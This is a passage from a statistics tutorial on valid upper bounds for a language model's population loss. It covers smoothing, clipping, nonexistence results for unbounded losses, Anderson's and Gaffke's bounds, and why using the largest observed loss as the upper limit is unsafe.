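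These papers all include a penalty for the size of the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, also apply smoothing without that penalty, to models that they fixed before drawing the evaluation data. Their subject is sparse autoencoders, which are tools for rewriting a network's internal activity in terms of a small number of active features. They calculate a Hoeffding bound on each original model, after smoothing, as a point of comparison. They used sequences of 32 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Their results, in bits per token, were:

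| Model | Sequences | Smoothed loss | Upper bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.189 | 7.617 | 15.617 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.938 | 6.338 | 17.966 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.300 | 5.593 | 16.969 |

All three bounds are less than half the loss of uniform guessing. However, each is reported at the sample size where a different, looser bound first fell below uniform guessing, so the sample size depended partly on the evaluation data. The 5 percent failure probability therefore does not strictly apply to these bounds. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the crossing points are only descriptive.

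Their α is also much larger than the rule above gives. With α = 0.5, the range is almost exactly log₂ V, but smoothing can add a full bit to a token's loss, and no smoothed loss can be lower than about 1 bit. For Llama-3-8B, the margin plus the most that smoothing can add to a token's loss is 1.29 bits. With α = 0.017, the value the rule gives for 5,008 sequences, the total would be 0.42 bits. A large α makes more sense for their main bound, which contains several terms proportional to the range.

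### What a bound on the smoothed model leaves out

These bounds apply to the smoothed model, not the original. Suppose the original model gives a correct token a probability of exactly zero on one document in a million. Its population loss is then infinite. The smoothed model's loss on the same document is at most 22.26 bits, so such documents barely affect its population loss. The validation set would probably contain no such document, and an upper bound of 3.272 bits could be correct for the smoothed model but wrong for the original.

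The smoothed model's population loss is at most 0.0145 bits above the original's, but it can be any amount below it. Subtracting 0.0145 bits from a lower bound on the smoothed model's loss therefore gives a lower bound on the original's, while an upper bound on the smoothed model's loss does not limit how high the original's can be.

The developer can use the smoothed model for tasks that need probabilities, such as compressing files, but few people would want to generate text with it. With α = 0.01, about one token in a hundred would come from the uniform distribution, so a 500-token answer would contain about five random tokens.

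If the system always picks the most probable token, smoothing doesn't change the text, because multiplying every probability by the same factor and adding the same constant keeps the tokens in the same order. But for such a system, the error rate may be more natural to bound than the logarithmic loss, and it has a range of 1 without smoothing.

### Clipping the loss

The developer could also change the loss instead of the model. Clipping from above replaces every loss greater than a threshold τ with τ. The clipped loss lies between 0 and τ, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. In the running example, a threshold of 10 bits, fixed in advance, changes none of the 10,000 losses. The margin is 0.122 bits, and the upper bound on the expected clipped loss is 3.122 bits.

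This is lower than 3.272, but it is a bound on a different quantity. Any loss ℓ is the sum of its clipped value and its excess over the threshold:

ℓ = min(ℓ, τ) + max(ℓ − τ, 0).

The population loss is therefore the expected clipped loss plus the expected excess, and the bound covers only the first term. In the earlier example, one document in 20,000 has a loss 400 bits higher than the rest. These documents add 0.02 bits to the population loss, and clipping removes nearly all of that. If their losses were 4 million bits higher instead, the population loss would be about 203 bits, but the expected clipped loss would still be about 3.0 bits.

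Clipping also changes the comparison with uniform guessing. If the developer clips each token's loss at 10 bits, every probability below 1/1,024 counts as 1/1,024. Over 50,257 tokens, these probabilities would add up to at least 49 instead of 1, so no real model could achieve such losses on every token. A bound of 10 bits is vacuous because even the worst model's clipped loss is at most 10 bits. Smoothing also raises small probabilities, but it lowers the probabilities of other tokens to do so, and the measured loss includes the effect of that reduction.

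A clipped loss is a reasonable target if the threshold reflects a real limit on what the user can lose. For example, if a contract caps an insurer's payments at $1 million per claim, the clipped loss is the insurer's actual loss. Clipping also gives valid lower bounds, because the population loss can't be less than the expected clipped loss. The developer can conclude that the original model's population loss is at least 3.0 − 0.122 = 2.878 bits, with a failure probability of 5 percent, without assuming anything about the upper limit of the loss.

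### Why an unlimited loss has no general upper bound

R. R. Bahadur and L. J. Savage proved in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956) that no useful formula gives an upper bound for the original model and the original loss without an upper limit on the loss. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) treats random variables that are never negative, which include all the losses above.

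Let U be any procedure that takes n losses and returns an upper bound, possibly infinite, on the expected loss. Suppose that, for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean, the bound is below that mean with probability at most δ. Then, for every such distribution, the bound is finite with probability at most δ.

To prove this, let F be any distribution with a finite mean, and let M be any number. Let G be a distribution that draws from F with probability 1 − ε and otherwise produces a loss K greater than M/ε. The mean of G is at least εK, so it is greater than M.

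With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, all n losses in a sample from G come from F, and U then behaves exactly as it would on a sample from F. Therefore

P(U < M under G) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ × P(U < M under F).

But the mean of G is greater than M, so whenever U is below M, it has failed as a bound for G. Since U is valid for G, this happens with probability at most δ, and

P(U < M under F) ≤ δ/(1 − ε)ⁿ.

We can make ε as small as we like if we increase K to match, so the probability under F that U is below M is at most δ. This holds for every M, so the probability under F that U is finite is also at most δ.

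Suppose n is 10,000, M is 100 bits and ε is one in a million, so that K is just over 100 million bits. Then 99 percent of samples from G contain only losses from F. A procedure with δ = 0.05 can therefore return a bound below 100 bits on at most 5.05 percent of samples from F, even if the losses under F are always close to 3 bits.

No valid procedure gives finite bounds more often than one that ignores the data and returns 0 with probability δ and infinity otherwise. This procedure is valid because it can fail only when it returns 0.

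As Chen sets out, the original theorem applies more generally, to any class of distributions that meets three conditions: every distribution in the class has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class, and any mixture of two distributions in the class also belongs to it. The theorem also covers procedures that use random numbers or determine how many losses to collect during collection. It does not apply when the losses have a known range [a, b], because no distribution on [a, b] has a mean above b, so the second condition fails. The normal approximation avoids the theorem only in the limit as n grows, because no single n is large enough for every distribution with finite variance.

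### Assuming a limit on the variance

The theorem also does not apply when the variance is limited, because a mixture of two distributions with very different means can have a larger variance than either. Several methods assume that the standard deviation of the loss is at most some number σ, without limiting individual losses.

The simplest bound uses Chebyshev's inequality. If each loss has a standard deviation of at most σ, the average of n independent losses has a variance of at most σ²/n, so the validation loss is more than t below the population loss with probability at most σ²/(nt²). Setting this probability equal to δ gives a margin of t = σ/√(nδ). With n = 10,000 and an assumed σ of 0.5 bits, the margin is 0.022 bits at δ = 0.05 but 5 bits at δ = one in a million.

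The margin from *median-of-means* grows more slowly than Chebyshev's as δ shrinks. The developer divides the documents into k equal groups, averages the losses within each group and takes the median of the k averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, a group's average is more than 2σ√(k/n) below the population loss with probability at most 1/4. The median can be that low only if at least half of the group averages are. Whether a group's average is too low is a zero-one outcome, which has a known range, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the number of such groups and bounds the failure probability by exp(−k/8). At δ = 0.05, the developer needs 24 groups and the margin is 0.049 bits, which is larger than Chebyshev's. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the developer needs 111 groups, but the margin is only 0.105 bits.

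Olivier Catoni published an estimator with a still smaller margin in 2012. The estimate is the number θ for which the values ψ(λ(ℓᵢ − θ)) add up to zero, where λ is a constant that depends on n, δ and σ. If ψ(x) were x, the estimate would be the ordinary average. Catoni's ψ is close to x when x is small but grows only logarithmically when x is large. In the running example, a document whose loss is 400 bits above the estimate would count as if its loss were about 110 bits above it.

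Hoeffding's proof needs the range to bound the expected value of an exponential. Catoni chose a logarithmic ψ so that exp(ψ(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2 and exp(−ψ(x)) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. The expected values of these two polynomials depend only on the mean and variance of the loss, so a bound on the variance is enough. The margin is about σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which is 0.012 bits at δ = 0.05 and 0.026 bits at δ = 10⁻⁶.

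These margins are much smaller than Hoeffding's 0.272 bits, but only because they assume a σ of 0.5. A developer who knows only the range can guarantee only that σ is at most half the range, or 11.1 bits. With that value, Catoni's margin is also 0.272 bits.

The 0.5 is the sample's standard deviation, and we cannot verify a limit on the variance from a sample, just as we cannot verify an upper limit on the loss. In the population with the rare 400-bit documents, the true standard deviation is about 2.9, but most samples contain none of those documents and have a standard deviation of about 0.5. On such a sample, Catoni's method with σ = 0.5 gives an upper bound of about 3.012, which is below the population loss of 3.02. With the correct σ, the margin would be 0.070 bits and the bound would hold. Larger rare losses would raise the variance without limit, but would not change the samples that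 contain none of them.

A limit on the variance therefore has to come from outside the sample, for example from the physics of a measuring instrument. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues review methods that assume even more, such as tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. That assumption is natural for linear regression with normally distributed errors, but they found no comparable basis for one about a language model's logarithmic loss, so they used smoothing instead.

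## Replacing the lower limit with the smallest observed loss

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to b − a. In an upper bound on the population loss, the smallest loss in the validation set can replace a at the same δ, but the largest cannot replace b. The reason is that the sample can miss rare documents. Suppose one document in a million has a loss far below all the others, and the developer's sample contains none of these documents. They make the population loss lower than the sample suggests, so an upper bound that ignores them still holds but is looser than necessary. If the missing documents have very high losses instead, the population loss is higher than the sample suggests, and ignoring them can make the bound wrong.

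### A floor fixed in advance

Clipping from below replaces every loss under a floor r with r. This never lowers a loss, so the expected clipped loss is at least L. The clipped losses lie between r and b, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≤ (average of the clipped losses) + (b − r)c.

Here c = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is the square root that multiplies the range in Hoeffding's margin. In the running example, c is 0.01224. The developer only has to choose r before seeing the losses, and the loss doesn't need a lower limit. For example, a trading program's loss could be the money it loses in a day, with profits counted as negative losses. Its owner may know that it can't lose more than the money in the account, but not know the most it can gain.

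A higher floor narrows the margin but may raise the average loss. In the running example, a floor of 1 bit changes none of the losses and gives an upper bound of 3.260 bits, compared with 3.272 from the guaranteed lower limit. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, a floor of 2 bits raises the average by about 0.004 and gives a bound of 3.252, while a floor of 3 bits raises it by about 0.2 and gives 3.435.

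The same c works for all possible floors at once, so a developer can use the best floor, or at least the smallest observed loss, after seeing the losses. The argument above does not show this, because it applies only to a floor that does not depend on the data. Choosing α from eight values after seeing the data added ln 8 to ln(1/δ), but that correction does not extend to floors, because there are infinitely many of them.

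### An inequality for the whole distribution

The *cumulative distribution function* F(x) is the probability that the loss on a fresh example is at most x. Its *empirical* counterpart F̂(x) is the share of validation losses that are at most x. In the running example, F̂ is 0 below 1 bit, rises by 1/10,000 at each observed loss, and is 1 from 6 bits upwards.

For a single value of x, F̂(x) is the average of n zero-one outcomes with expected value F(x). By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds F(x) by more than c with probability at most δ. The one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality extends this to every x at once. If δ is at most 1/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

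F(x) ≥ F̂(x) − c for every x.

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published the inequality in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. With Massart's constant, c is the same as for a single x. The restriction on δ hardly matters, since few people would want a bound that fails more than half the time.

The inequality requires all the losses to have the same distribution. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) point out in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* that Hoeffding's inequality only requires them to be independent. The difference matters if, for instance, a developer draws exactly 5,000 news articles and 5,000 legal documents instead of drawing 10,000 documents from a mixture of the two.

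### Anderson's bound

To get from F to the population loss, we can write the mean as an area. If the loss on an example is ℓ, the values of x between ℓ and b form an interval of length b − ℓ. These are the values up to b for which the statement "the loss is at most x" is true. Averaging over examples gives b − L on one side and the area under F on the other, so

L = b − ∫ F(x) dx,

where the integral covers all x up to b. In the same way, L̂ is b minus the area under F̂.

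A lower distribution function therefore means a higher mean. Learned-Miller and Mears (2012), in *Bounding the Mean and the Variance*, use this to find the worst case: of all the distribution functions that stay within a band around F̂, the one along the band's lower edge has the highest mean. Since F can't be negative, the lower edge is F̂(x) − c or zero, whichever is larger. With probability at least 1 − δ,

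L ≤ b − ∫ max(0, F̂(x) − c) dx.

The statistician T. W. Anderson published this bound in 1969. It does not contain *a*, because F̂ is zero below the smallest observed loss and the area starts there.

Now let m be the smallest observed loss. Between m and b, the integrand is at least F̂(x) − c, so the area is at least (b − L̂) − (b − m)c. Substituting this into Anderson's bound gives

Anderson's bound ≤ L̂ + (b − m)c ≤ L̂ + (b − a)c.

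The middle expression is Hoeffding's bound with the smallest observed loss, m, in place of the lower limit, a. The last expression is Hoeffding's bound, which is at least as large because m cannot be less than a. The other two bounds hold if Anderson's does, so replacing a with m is valid. Anderson's bound is also never worse than Hoeffding's.

We can also picture the bound as a movement of probability. The sample puts probability 1/n on each observed loss. Remove a total probability of c from the smallest losses, starting with the lowest, and put it all on the upper limit b. The mean of the new distribution is Anderson's bound, and the margin is

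c × (b − the average of the losses that gave up probability).

Hoeffding's margin is what this formula would give if all the removed probability came from a.

Anderson's bound is also the lowest bound that any floor r gives. With a floor of r, the clipped average plus its margin equals b minus the integral of F̂(x) − c from r to b. This bound is smallest when r is the point where F̂ rises past c, which for the developer is the 123rd smallest loss. So a developer can choose the best floor after seeing the losses without increasing c.

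The gain disappears if many losses are already at the lower limit. For a zero-one loss with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, if a classifier is right on more than 1.2 percent of the examples, all the removed probability comes from losses of zero, and the bound above equals Hoeffding's. Anderson's original version is slightly tighter because it replaces c with the exact value for each n. For δ = 0.05, the exact value is 0.509 at n = 5, where c is 0.547, but at n = 10,000 it is only about 0.1 percent smaller than c.

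### A calculation with five losses

Suppose a loss lies between 0 and 10, and five validation examples have losses of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, which average 4. We set δ = 0.202 so that c is 0.4. To find Anderson's bound, we lower F̂ by 0.4 and add up the area that remains:

| Values of x | F̂(x) | Lowered by 0.4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
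| 5 to 7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 7 to 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The total area is 2.8, so Anderson's bound is 10 − 2.8 = 7.2. We get the same result by moving the full probability of 0.2 at each of the losses 1 and 3 to 10, which makes the new mean 0.2 × (4 + 5 + 7) + 0.4 × 10 = 7.2.

Hoeffding's bound is 4 + 10 × 0.4 = 8.0, and replacing the lower limit with the smallest observed loss reduces it to 4 + 9 × 0.4 = 7.6. If the lower limit were −1,000 instead of 0, Hoeffding's bound would be 408, which is useless because no loss can exceed 10. The other two bounds would not change.

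### The effect in the running example

The developer's smallest loss is 1 bit and the upper limit is 22.26 bits. Replacing the guaranteed lower limit with 1 bit reduces the margin from 0.272 to 21.26 × 0.01224 = 0.260 bits, and the upper bound from 3.272 to 3.260 bits. Anderson's bound depends on all the losses. If they are roughly normally distributed, the smallest 1.2 percent average about 1.7 bits, and the bound is about 3.252 bits.

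These reductions are small because most of the range lies above the observed losses. Even if every document had a loss of exactly 3.0 bits, Anderson's margin would still be 19.26 × 0.01224 = 0.236 bits.

Replacing the lower limit helps more when the losses are closer to the upper limit. Suppose the developer instead uses each document's token error rate as the loss, and the lowest observed rate is 0.3. The upper limit is 1, so the margin falls from 1.22 to 0.86 percentage points.

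For a lower bound on the population loss, the two limits swap roles, so the lower limit must be known and the largest observed loss can replace the upper limit. The developer's largest loss is 6 bits, and using it reduces the margin below the average from 0.272 to 0.073 bits, which raises the lower bound from 2.728 to 2.927 bits. Learned-Miller and Thomas use the same reversal for values between 0 and 1, obtaining lower bounds by applying an upper bound to 1 minus each value.

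### A tighter bound from random heights

Anderson's bound moves probability c to the upper limit, which is more than the sample supports. In the running example, it allows 1.2 percent of documents to have the highest possible loss, although none of the 10,000 had a loss above 6. If even 0.03 percent of documents had losses above 6, a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them only about 5 percent of the time. The band has the same width everywhere, although F should be easier to estimate precisely near the ends of the distribution than in the middle. Learned-Miller and Mears describe a band that is narrower near the ends. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) reports that several such variants give tighter bounds for some samples and looser bounds for others, and that none is known to improve on Anderson's original for every sample.

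Phan and colleagues found a bound that is at least as tight for every sample. They start from the fact that, for a continuous distribution, the values of F at the n sorted losses behave like n sorted random numbers from a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a rule that ranks all possible samples from low to high, such as the value of Anderson's bound.
2. Draw n uniform random numbers and sort them, to serve as the heights of the distribution function at the sorted losses.
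3. Among all samples that rank no higher than the observed one, find the one that gives the highest mean with these heights, with any remaining probability placed on b.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and take the value that a fraction 1 − δ of these means do not exceed.

The bound is valid for any ranking rule. If the rule is Anderson's bound, the result is never above Anderson's bound. Any improvement comes from the lower limit, because the search in the third step only considers losses of at least a. Without a lower limit, the result equals Anderson's bound. So a known lower limit can still be useful, and the proof does not allow replacing it with the smallest observed loss here.

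In their main simulations, Phan and colleagues used losses between 0 and 1 and a failure probability of 0.05. For each sample size, they drew 10,000 samples from each of three distributions: one with most values near 0, one uniform, and one with most values near 1. Their bound was lower on average than Anderson's when most values were near 0, and close to it when most were near 1. It was below Hoeffding's for all three distributions. Ranking samples by their average squared loss instead gave substantially tighter bounds in these simulations.

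The calculation takes a few seconds for 50 losses, with 10,000 repetitions of the random draw. Each repetition requires an optimization with one variable per loss, so the method is much less convenient for 10,000 documents.

### Gaffke's bound

A simpler calculation gives an even tighter bound. Add the upper limit b to the n observed losses, and average all n + 1 numbers with random weights. The weights D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ are the lengths of the pieces into which n uniform random points divide an interval of length 1. The bound is the value that

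D₀b + D₁ℓ₁ + … + Dₙℓₙ

exceeds with probability δ. Only the weights are random here, since the losses are the ones the developer observed.

Gaffke's bound uses the same calculation as the bound of Phan and colleagues, but applies it only to the observed sample. Phan and colleagues take the largest result over a set of samples that includes the observed one, so Gaffke's bound is never above theirs. For the five losses above, Gaffke's bound is about 5.9, compared with 7.2 for Anderson's bound. For a zero-one loss, Gaffke's bound is the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard exact bound on a proportion.

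Nobody proved that the bound was valid until 2026. Gaffke introduced the underlying test in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean* (2005) and conjectured that its error rate never exceeds the stated level. Learned-Miller and Thomas later rediscovered the bound, but could prove its coverage only for losses that take two values, one of them the upper limit. In 2021, Phan and colleagues still listed it among the bounds without a proof. In July 2026, Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture for every sample size in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*.

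Their theorem concerns independent quantities that are never negative. It applies to a loss ℓ through the ratio (b − ℓ)/(b − θ), where θ is any candidate value below b for the population loss. The ratio is never negative, because no loss exceeds b, and its mean is at most 1 if the population loss is at least θ. Gaffke's test rejects θ if the probability that the random average above reaches θ is at most δ, and the upper bound is the lowest θ that the test rejects. Like Anderson's bound, this bound doesn't need a lower limit on the loss. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, add that the losses can have different distributions, as long as they are independent and have the same mean.

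In the running example, Gaffke's bound is about 3.011 bits. Its margin of 0.011 bits is close to the normal approximation's 0.008 and about one twenty-fifth of Hoeffding's, with the same coverage guarantee as Hoeffding's. The upper limit still matters, but much less. Doubling it to 44.5 bits would increase the margin to about 0.015 bits.

Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compares the methods on small samples whose values are 0, ½ or 1. He calculated the exact coverage of two-sided 95 percent intervals for 3,321 distributions, by going through every possible sample:

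| Method | Mean width, n = 5 | Mean width, n = 10 | Mean width, n = 30 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 | 95.4% |
| Anderson | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.426 | 99.1% |
| Hoeffding | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 | 99.1% |
| Student-t | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 | 31.4% |

Gaffke's intervals were 19 to 37 percent shorter than Anderson's and only slightly longer than the Student-t intervals. The coverage of the Student-t intervals fell to 31 percent for some distributions. For losses that take a limited number of known values, Abraham also provides software that calculates an interval in under a millisecond for any sample size.

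Ming and colleagues proved that as the sample grows, the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the normal approximation. In their simulations with 1,000 draws from a uniform distribution on [0, 1], Gaffke's 95 percent intervals had an average width of 0.0367. The normal approximation gives about 0.0358, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.0859.

Ming and colleagues constructed valid intervals that are never longer than Gaffke's and are sometimes shorter, but they found the difference too small to matter much in practice.

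Any further improvement would have to rank samples differently. Phan and Learned-Miller (2026) show in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* that each way of ranking samples has a tightest valid bound, which is the solution of an optimization problem. Hoeffding's bound ranks samples only by their average, and it is looser than the tightest bound for that ranking, at least in the cases they solved. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) prove in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* that Gaffke's bound is already the tightest for its own ranking.

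## Replacing the upper limit with the largest observed loss

When the known upper limit gives a wide margin, or no upper limit is known, a developer can put the observed range into Hoeffding's formula, but the resulting bound has no guarantee, unlike one that replaces only the lower limit. The developer's losses run from 1 to 6 bits, so the margin becomes 5 × 0.01224 = 0.061 bits instead of 0.272, and the upper bound becomes 3.061 bits instead of 3.272. If a sample happens to miss the documents with the highest losses, its average is too low and its observed range is too narrow, so the formula gives a small margin when the developer needs a large one.

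### What the shortcut does bound

Macke, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Approximate Aggregation with Distribution-Sensitive Interval Guarantees*, studied this asymmetry between the two limits for databases that estimate the average of a column from a sample of its rows. Their upper bound uses the smallest value in the sample in place of the lower limit but keeps the true upper limit b. They hypothesized that every upper bound needs b. For independent draws, this follows from Bahadur and Savage's theorem, since a valid bound that did not use b would be valid however large b was.

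Their proof also helps explain what goes wrong with the shortcut. Let M be the largest loss in the sample. Given M, the other n − 1 losses are a random sample from the documents whose losses lie below M. M is a true upper limit for those documents, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them.

In the running example, the other 9,999 losses average 2.9997 bits, and the resulting upper bound is again 3.061. The shortcut therefore gives a valid bound on the expected loss of documents *below the largest observed loss*. But if a fraction q of documents have higher losses, the population loss is

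L = (1 − q) × (expected loss below M) + q × (expected loss above M),

and the shortcut treats q as zero. Macke and colleagues use this argument for lower bounds, where it is safe to leave out the highest values because they can only raise the average.

The largest value is a valid upper limit if it comes from the whole population, not just the sample. The database in Macke and colleagues records limits for each column as it loads the data, so they cover every row, including rows the program never samples. A developer who evaluates a model on new documents has no such record.

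### A loss that is almost always zero

Suppose a loss equals B with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the population loss is pB. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, all n validation losses are 0. The average and the observed range are then both 0, so using the largest observed loss in place of B gives an upper bound of 0, although the population loss is positive.

When p = 1/n, the chance of such a sample is about 37 percent unless n is very small. When p = 1/(100n), it is 99 percent. The shortcut's coverage can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, whatever δ the developer chose. Choosing a smaller δ or doubling the observed range as a safety factor doesn't help, because both only multiply an observed range of zero.

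The shortcut is invalid for any positive B, including B = 1, which is the zero-one loss. A classifier that errs on one example in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of making no errors on 10,000 examples, and the shortcut then gives an upper bound of zero on the error rate. Few people would mind that mistake, since the true error rate is only 0.01 percent. But if each error incurs a loss of B = 10 million, the population loss is 1,000, and the shortcut still gives a bound of zero in the same 37 percent of samples.

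Several common methods fail on these samples too. The normal approximation has a margin of zero, as it did for Langford's error-free classifier. The *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty of an average by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the observed losses. If all the observed losses are 0, all the redrawn ones are too, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. Phan and colleagues list Student's t and several versions of the bootstrap among the methods whose coverage is known to fall short for some distributions.

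### How extreme the missing losses must be

Most samples have some spread, which gives the shortcut a positive margin. The shortcut fails only if the missing losses are common enough to raise the population loss by more than that margin, but rare enough to be absent from a sample.

Suppose most documents have ordinary losses, with an observed range of R, and a fraction p have losses that exceed the ordinary mean by D. These rare documents raise the population loss by pD. If a sample contains none of them, and we ignore the sampling error in the ordinary losses, the shortcut's bound is too low whenever

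pD > R√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

A sample misses the rare documents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is more than δ as long as p is below about ln(1/δ)/n. Some value of p meets both conditions if

D/R > √(n/(2 ln(1/δ))).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 41. So the shortcut fails more often than the stated 5% if rare losses can exceed the mean by more than about 41 times the observed range.

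For the developer, 41 times the observed range is about 204 bits. Without smoothing, some documents could have losses 400 bits above the rest. If one document in 5,000 is like this, the population loss rises by 0.08 bits, more than the shortcut's margin of 0.061, and about 13.5 percent of samples contain no such document. If one in 20,000 is like this, as in the example where the normal approximation failed, the population loss rises by 0.02 bits, which the shortcut's margin happens to cover. If the sample contains no such documents, the developer can't tell which of these populations it came from.

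Smoothing makes the shortcut much safer in the running example because no document's loss can exceed 22.26 bits. That limit is 19.26 bits above the average, or less than four observed ranges. A type of document that samples miss 5 percent of the time makes up about 0.03 percent of the distribution, so it can add at most 0.006 bits to the population loss, about a tenth of the shortcut's margin.

This is reassuring for the developer's sample, but it depends on the observed range being as wide as 5 bits. If the ordinary losses all lay between 2.8 and 3.2 bits, the shortcut's margin would be 0.0049 bits, and rare documents at the upper limit would be 48 observed ranges above the mean. With 2.6 such documents per 10,000, the population loss would rise by 0.0050 bits, and about 7 percent of samples would miss them all. A smaller validation set also makes the shortcut less reliable. For n = 100,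 the threshold falls from 41 observed ranges to about 4. A sample of 100 documents would probably have an observed range of about 2.5 bits, which would put documents at the upper limit nearly 8 observed ranges above the mean.

The shortcut fails whenever the ratio exceeds the threshold, but it can also fail below the threshold, because the calculation ignores the sampling error in the ordinary losses and considers only one kind of rare document. It can fail even without rare losses. In an extreme case, with two losses drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortcut's bound falls below the true mean about 18 percent of the time, because the two losses are often close together, which makes the observed range much too small.

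### Rare and very costly errors

The shortcut is most dangerous when a rare mistake costs far more than the common ones. In the fire alarm example from the first section, a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner and a missed fire costs 3,000,000. Suppose each validation example is one day, and the alarm gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days and misses a fire on one day in 100,000. The expected loss is then 50 kroner a day, 20 from false alarms and 30 from missed fires.

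About 90 percent of samples of 10,000 days contain no missed fire. In these samples, the average loss is close to 20 kroner, the observed range is 2,000 kroner, and the shortcut's margin is 24 kroner, so the bound is about 44 kroner, below the true expected loss of 50. A missed fire costs about 1,500 times the observed range, far above the threshold of 41. If the alarm missed a fire on one day in 10,000, the expected loss would be 320 kroner, and the shortcut would still give a bound of about 44 kroner in more than a third of samples.

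The same pattern may apply to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring them, warns that improbable but severe events could come to dominate the expected loss if developers make little effort to control extreme risks. A record of many small claims would then be a poor guide to the expected loss, and the largest claim so far would be a poor substitute for an upper limit.

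### Stark's simulation

The statistician Philip Stark simulated a similar failure in *The Kaplan-Wald Confidence Bound for a Nonnegative Mean*. In his populations, a value equals 1 with some fixed probability, called the weight of the *point mass*, and otherwise comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. He used Student's t to calculate nominal 95 percent lower bounds on the mean. Subtracting every value from 1 converts this to the problem here, because the values become losses that are usually 0 and occasionally larger, and the lower bounds become upper bounds.

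With a weight of 0.999 on the point mass, the true mean is 0.9995. Stark drew 10,000 samples of each size. Their coverage nearly equals the chance that a sample contains any value other than 1:

| Sample size | Coverage of the Student-t bound | Chance of drawing any other value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.48% | 2.47% |
| 50 | 4.69% | 4.88% |
| 100 | 9.15% | 9.52% |
| 400 | 32.84% | 32.98% |

If every value in a sample is 1, the standard deviation is 0 and the lower bound is 1, which is above the true mean. If even one value differs, the bound almost always falls below the true mean. A bound that uses the observed range would fail on the same samples, because their range is also 0.

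Stark's code appears to contain an error. It computes the lower bound by subtracting the critical value times the sample standard deviation from the sample mean, without dividing by √n. The published results are consistent with this. For a weight of 0.9 and 400 draws, the true mean is 0.95 and the average lower bound is 0.66, but the correct formula would give about 0.94. The intervals are therefore much too wide, and the Student-t method does slightly worse than the table suggests. With the division by √n, coverage at n = 400 would be about 31 percent. The correction doesn't affect samples in which every value is 1, since their standard deviation is zero.

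Stark ran the simulation to test a different bound, Kaplan–Wald, which assumes that no value is below 0. In the mirror image, this means assuming that no loss is above 1. The bound's coverage was at least 96.77 percent for every population and sample size he tried. With a weight of 0.999 and 25 draws, the average Kaplan–Wald lower bound was 0.885, compared with 0.995 for Student's t. Most of that gap is justified, because 25 draws provide little information about values that appear once in a thousand.

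### What the largest loss does limit

A sample from this population needs about 3,000 draws to have at least a 95 percent chance of containing a value other than 1. This number is three divided by the probability of such a value. We can reverse the calculation to find what the largest observed loss implies about larger ones.

Choose a fraction q, and let x be the loss that exactly a fraction q of documents exceed. The largest observed loss M can have more than a fraction q of documents above it only if M is below x, which means that all n observed losses are below x. The probability of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ and solving for q shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

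P(a new loss exceeds M) ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

When n is large, the right-hand side is close to ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at δ = 0.05. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3 documents in 10,000 have a loss above 6 bits. The bound needs no correction for M's dependence on the sample, because the argument uses the fixed value x.

Statisticians call the version for events the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series,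 the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 patients and no events, the rule gives a limit of 15 percent, and the exact limit is 14 percent.

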